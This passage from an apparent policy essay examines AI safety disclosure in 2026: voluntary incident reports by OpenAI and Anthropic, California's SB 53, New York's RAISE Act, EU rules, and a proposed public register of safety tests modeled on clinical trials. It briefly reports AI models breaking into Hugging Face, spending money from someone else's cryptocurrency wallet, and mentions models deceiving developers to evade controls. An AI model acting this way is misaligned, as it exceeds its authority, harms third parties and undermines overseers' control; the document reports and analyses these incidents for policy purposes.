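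Government pressure grew during the same months. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that two members of Congress cited the attack when they introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. But they had drafted the bill before anyone connected OpenAI with the attack, and the bill would not have required these reports because its reporting duty covered only events outside structured testing. By August and September, OpenAI said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases in its October report and notified each agency involved. A company gains less by hiding an incident from the public once officials know about it, so government pressure probably explains the October report better than the July ones.

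Leaks clearly mattered in the wiki case. After Reuters published its story, OpenAI said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents and promised a framework, which it announced on 16 September along with six more incidents. Dye's explanation partly covers leaks too, because a leak shows customers that a company has been holding something back. Customers should then raise their estimate of *p* for that company, so it gains less by staying silent about anything else.

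The companies stress their openness. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company was disclosing voluntarily and hoped to inform shared standards and regulations. That hope is partly self-interested, since a company that publishes first can influence what governments require of everyone. But both companies took steps that would be risky if they had much to hide. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, publish an independent assessment of its models' behavior. Anthropic agreed to let METR see records from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who could share confidential information.

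These explanations can all be true. Anthropic published its July report mainly because of OpenAI's example, without which it might not have searched when it did. OpenAI's first report had more to do with the likelihood that Hugging Face would identify the company, and its later reports came after a leak.

OpenAI's framework could make its future silence easier to interpret. Once the company decides that an incident is ready to disclose, it aims to publish within six business days, or within 12 if the incident needs a minor investigation. If outsiders trusted these deadlines, a few weeks without a report would suggest that OpenAI knew of no new incidents of these kinds. But complex cases, especially those involving other companies, follow a slower process, and the worst incidents are likely to be among them. The deadlines also don't cover incidents that OpenAI hasn't found. One of its models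 spent money from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet on 26 June, and OpenAI didn't discover this until September.

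## California's SB 53: what changes when developers must say which tests they ran

OpenAI and Anthropic published most of their 2026 incident reports by choice. California already had a law on serious AI incidents, but the state decided that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Since January 2026, the same law has required the largest developers to publish a summary of certain safety assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.

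The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, follows the "trust but verify" approach of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy, so the evidence is intended for officials as well as customers.

### What a developer must publish

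SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later rounds of training count towards the total. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer only has to give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with the company's website and a way to contact it, so its report can leave out safety results.

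A large developer must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its own safety framework, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information counts as the report. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

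SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. A framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, tests models against them and uses outside assessors. But the law doesn't specify which tests to run or what counts as passing. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill simply requires developers to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks.

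The law therefore doesn't cover most of the jailbreak and refusal scores that developers publish, unless a developer's framework uses them to judge catastrophic risk. OpenAI could still release a model like GPT-4.1 without publishing its StrongReject score.

### What only officials see

Large developers must also assess the risks of using their models inside the company, but they send summaries of those assessments confidentially to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The public cannot obtain any of these reports through a records request. From 2027, the office will publish only anonymous incident totals.

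The law defines an incident narrowly. Most kinds require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that injures nobody can easily fall outside the definition. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and clearly increases catastrophic risk.

An amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York's law closely into line with California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The law, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires the same public reports at release but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

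The European Union relies more on private reporting. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories give their model documentation to the AI Office when it asks and, within 14 days, to businesses that build on the model. The Code recommends publishing the documentation but doesn't require it. Signatories also report serious incidents to the AI Office and national authorities, as Baker Botts' *EU Releases General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

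| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | European Union, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Public at release | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | The same | Public release of model documentation recommended |
| Officials only | Internal-use assessments, incident reports | The same | Documentation on request, incident reports |
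| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The European penalty figures come from *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Private reporting did not help European politicians much in July 2026. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

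### A missing test becomes easier to see

Suppose a large developer's report on a new AI model gives hacking results but doesn't mention biology. Before 2026, a reader couldn't tell whether the company had no biology result or was hiding a bad one, which is the uncertainty in Dye's model. Under SB 53, if the company is obeying the law, the omission means it made no biology assessment under its framework.

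In the theoretical model with scores from 0 to 100, suppose developers test half of their AI models and buyers can't tell which half. Developers then publish results for 29.3% of all their models, and buyers value a model without published results at 41.4. If developers had to reveal whether they had tested each model, but not the results, buyers would know when a result was being withheld. Developers would therefore publish results for all of the 50% they had tested, and buyers would value the untested models at 50. This assumes that developers don't test less in response, though the GPT-4.1 example showed why they might.

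The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Bar-Gill and Porat's suspicious buyer could now ask a developer whether it had run a virology test and got a bad result. The developer could refuse to answer, but the buyer would learn something from the refusal.

SB 53 also gives some protection to employees who work on these risks. A developer may not punish them for telling the authorities about a serious danger or a violation of the law, so a company that hides an assessment is more likely to be exposed.

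A developer has to summarise only assessments made "pursuant to" its framework, which is the biggest gap. It could run an informal test, dislike the result, and leave that test out of the formal assessment. Whether this would break the law probably depends on the framework's wording and on whether the published summary was misleading.

Developers also have some say over which models need a report. OpenAI decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, whereas SB 53 defines frontier models by a count of computing operations, which outsiders usually don't know. A company's framework also describes how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report.

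Google's Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer, shows how much it can matter whether developers say which tests they ran. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes Google's update to Deep Think on 12 February 2026. The updated version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google spokesperson first said that the company's evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that it had run further safety tests.

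A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model that week. If so, users had the new model before its safety results, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro, though for a much shorter time. If Deep Think was still running on Gemini 3 Pro, the dispute is about how much a model can improve before its old safety results stop being a good guide.

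### A million-dollar penalty and permission to redact

In Verrecchia's explanation, developers withhold results because publishing has a cost. A legal duty offsets that cost by penalizing silence, as does a large customer that refuses to buy a model without a model card. Every developer publishes once the penalty it expects for silence, *L*, is at least as large as the cost of publishing.

SB 53 makes *L* fairly small. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, only large developers are liable, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A developer that launched a week before its report was ready could earn far more from the extra sales than it would pay in penalties.

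But a lawsuit from the attorney general would be public, which could worry large customers and investors much more than the penalty itself. Google's prompt cards of 2026 also suggest that a compliant report is cheap to produce, so a developer has little reason to risk a lawsuit.

The law lets developers redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. These exceptions cover most of the drawbacks of disclosure that could plausibly have kept Google quiet, apart from the delay itself. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

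As with Anthropic's redacted reports, readers know that something is missing but can't tell whether it is bad news. SB 53 doesn't require an outside reviewer like METR to read the redacted passages and report whether they change the conclusion. The attorney general could seek those passages in an investigation, but by then customers may have moved on to a newer model.

### Customers who never read the report

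Naive buyers benefit from a mandate because, once every developer has to publish, they no longer have to work out what a developer's silence means. But they still have to read the report, or rely on someone who has. A summary that a model is "below the critical threshold" means little to a customer who doesn't know where the company set the threshold or how hard it tried to make the model misbehave. A developer can also surround one worrying result with dozens of reassuring ones, which Milgrom's skeptical buyer would allow for but a naive reader of a long system card probably won't.

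A mandate makes even more difference when buyers are indifferent to safety, because explaining a developer's silence to them hardly helps. A law can make developers publish anyway, but it doesn't make customers pay more for a safer model, so the reward for scoring well remains small.

The results can still matter to people who aren't customers. Even if no Grok subscriber has opened a report, a legislator may use it to decide whether to regulate AI help with virology, or a researcher may use it to try to reproduce a model's score on a hacking test.

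### What changed in 2026

The biggest American developers were publishing safety results in the first half of 2026, but most had started before the law required it. xAI is the company most likely to have changed because of the law, since it released Grok 4 without a model card in July 2025 and said in December that it was complying with SB 53. But it published the Grok 4 card on 20 August, 40 days before the governor signed the bill. It may have been anticipating the law or responding to criticism.

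The company's later record also shows that a law doesn't guarantee prompt reports. The card for Grok 4.5 is dated six days after the model's launch in July 2026. If Grok 4.5 counts as a frontier model and that was the first version of the card, the company missed the deadline, unless it had published the required summaries elsewhere.

There is evidence that reports became more detailed in some ways and less detailed in others. Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks of its models in August 2026. But according to Gallagher, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law instead of using its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. The new framework defined levels of risk without tying safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the Responsible Scaling Policy's central commitment to pause development if it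 could not meet its safety standards.

Gallagher's group, which campaigns for stricter rules, takes this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to promise as little as possible. The law does give companies a reason to do that, because a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, and a vaguer framework may contain nothing specific enough to break. A company could therefore publish more results than before while making fewer binding promises about what it will do with them.

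A similar problem led to a dispute about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. OpenAI classed the model as "High" for hacking, a rating that seemed to require safeguards against misalignment under the company's framework. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear. SB 53 did not settle the dispute before release, but critics could challenge OpenAI's interpretation because the company had published both the framework and the model's risk level.

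California does not appear to have announced any penalties in SB 53's first 11 months. Developers may have largely complied, officials may still have been learning how to enforce the law, or violations may be hard to prove. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without strong outside verification, the state might act only on egregious cases.

It is hard to tell how much of the change in 2026 was due to California. The EU's rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, and the EU could enforce them from August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. That summer's incidents also gave developers other reasons to publish. Comparing reports from 2025 with those from late 2026 would not separate these effects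 from California's.

Comparing topics within the same reports would be more informative. Both California's law and the EU's cover hacking and loss of control, but Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks the EU's law covers, and SB 53 leaves it out. If sections on weapons and hacking grew in early 2026 while those on manipulation did not, California's law would be a more likely cause than the EU's.

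### Companies the law doesn't reach

By June 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral had published nothing about the weapons or hacking risks of their flagship models. SemiAnalysis's count of Chinese releases, which ran until September, suggests that publishing nothing was still normal in China. SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies, and Alibaba's revenue is far above the law's $500 million threshold. But if its models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, it has no duties under the law.

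Outsiders can't easily check that, so they may now wonder whether a silent company is breaking the law or exempt from it. The legislature seems to have anticipated the problem. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. In New York, large developers must register with the state, so officials at least will have a list. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the registration site, which opened on 10 November, is behind a login.

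The law also doesn't cover most companies that sell AI agents, because they build on somebody else's model. HubSpot, for example, doesn't have to publish the results of PacketLabs' attempts to break into its agents.

### Would outside audits help?

SB 53 lets developers set their own standards and judge whether they have met them. According to another California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030. The final text only requires developers to disclose the extent to which outsiders were involved. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) finds that the law matches ten principles for governing AI only partly or vaguely.

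Illinois went further in July 2026 with a law that requires independent audits of AI developers' safety practices (Dunne 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). An auditor can catch a developer that claims to have run a test it didn't run, or that leaves out an inconvenient one. But Gallagher points out that an audit is only as demanding as the framework it checks, and Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its thinner framework.

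AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A list of required tests might be out of date within a year. A duty to publish whatever tests the company chose avoids that problem but lets the company choose easy ones. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had given in to this pressure, but publication alone would not remove it.

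### A public register of tests

A narrower remedy would require developers to list each major safety test in a public register before they run it. An entry might name the model, the risk, the main measurement and the start date. The developer could keep the test questions secret. If the developer published no result, everyone would still know that a test had begun, which buyers don't know in Dye's model.

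A register would also make it harder for developers to run several versions of a test and publish only the best result. Suppose a model's true score is 50, but each version of the test is equally likely to produce any score from 40 to 60. A developer that runs three versions and publishes only the highest score will report 55 on average. SB 53's summaries might not reveal the other two.

Regulators have tried this remedy in medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 trials in US Food and Drug Administration files with what journals had published. The agency considered 38 favorable, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective.

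Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had unfavorable or doubtful results. A doctor who knew that one of these trials had gone unpublished could have been almost certain that its results were disappointing. Officials had the list of trials, but most doctors didn't. Reports that go only to officials in California or New York could leave AI customers in the same position as those doctors.

In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing trials that had not been publicly registered, and in 2007 American law required many trials to post their results as well. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined large government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit on their main measure. After 2000, when researchers had to register that measure in advance,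 only 2 of 25 did. Other things also changed, including the standard treatment that new drugs were compared against, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

Registration did much less to get results reported. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, followed 4,209 trials that the American law required to report results. Only 41% reported within the one-year deadline, and 64% had reported by the end of the study. The government could impose large daily fines but had not collected any.

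These trials were in a public register, so Dye's explanation can't account for why a third of the results are missing. Many of the researchers were at universities and had nothing to sell, so they had less to lose by not reporting, and companies were more likely to report on time. For AI, this suggests that a register would reveal missing results but would not be enough to make a developer publish them if its customers didn't care.

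### Would a register discourage testing?

A register could discourage testing in the same way as a duty to publish. Buyers can see who tested, so a developer that tests ends up publishing whatever it finds. If developers have no idea what a test will show, none of them will pay for one.

But if each developer already knows roughly what its score will be, those expecting good scores test, and buyers become suspicious of the others. The cost of the test works like Verrecchia's cost of publishing, so if a test costs 10, the threshold is 20 and four fifths of developers test. A large developer that has used its model internally for weeks is probably closer to this second case, so its decision not to register a virology test would be a warning.

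AI tests are also easier to hide than clinical trials, which need patients, doctors and ethics committees. An AI company can run a test privately overnight and register it the next day if it likes the result. Outside evaluators could make this harder by registering the tests they run. Four companies had an outside witness of this kind in Irregular, which knew about the 2026 break-ins. AI has no equivalent of the medical journals that can refuse unregistered results, but a large buyer such as the US government could refuse them.

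Even a bare list of tests can reveal sensitive information. Rivals can learn from an entry that a new model exists, and a sudden series of biology tests might suggest to an attacker that the model is worth trying. American medical rules offer a partial solution to the commercial problem by letting the makers of some unapproved devices delay public registration. An AI register could likewise record the start date privately and publish the entry on launch day. This would keep the model secret during development and still let customers see which tests had gone unreported.
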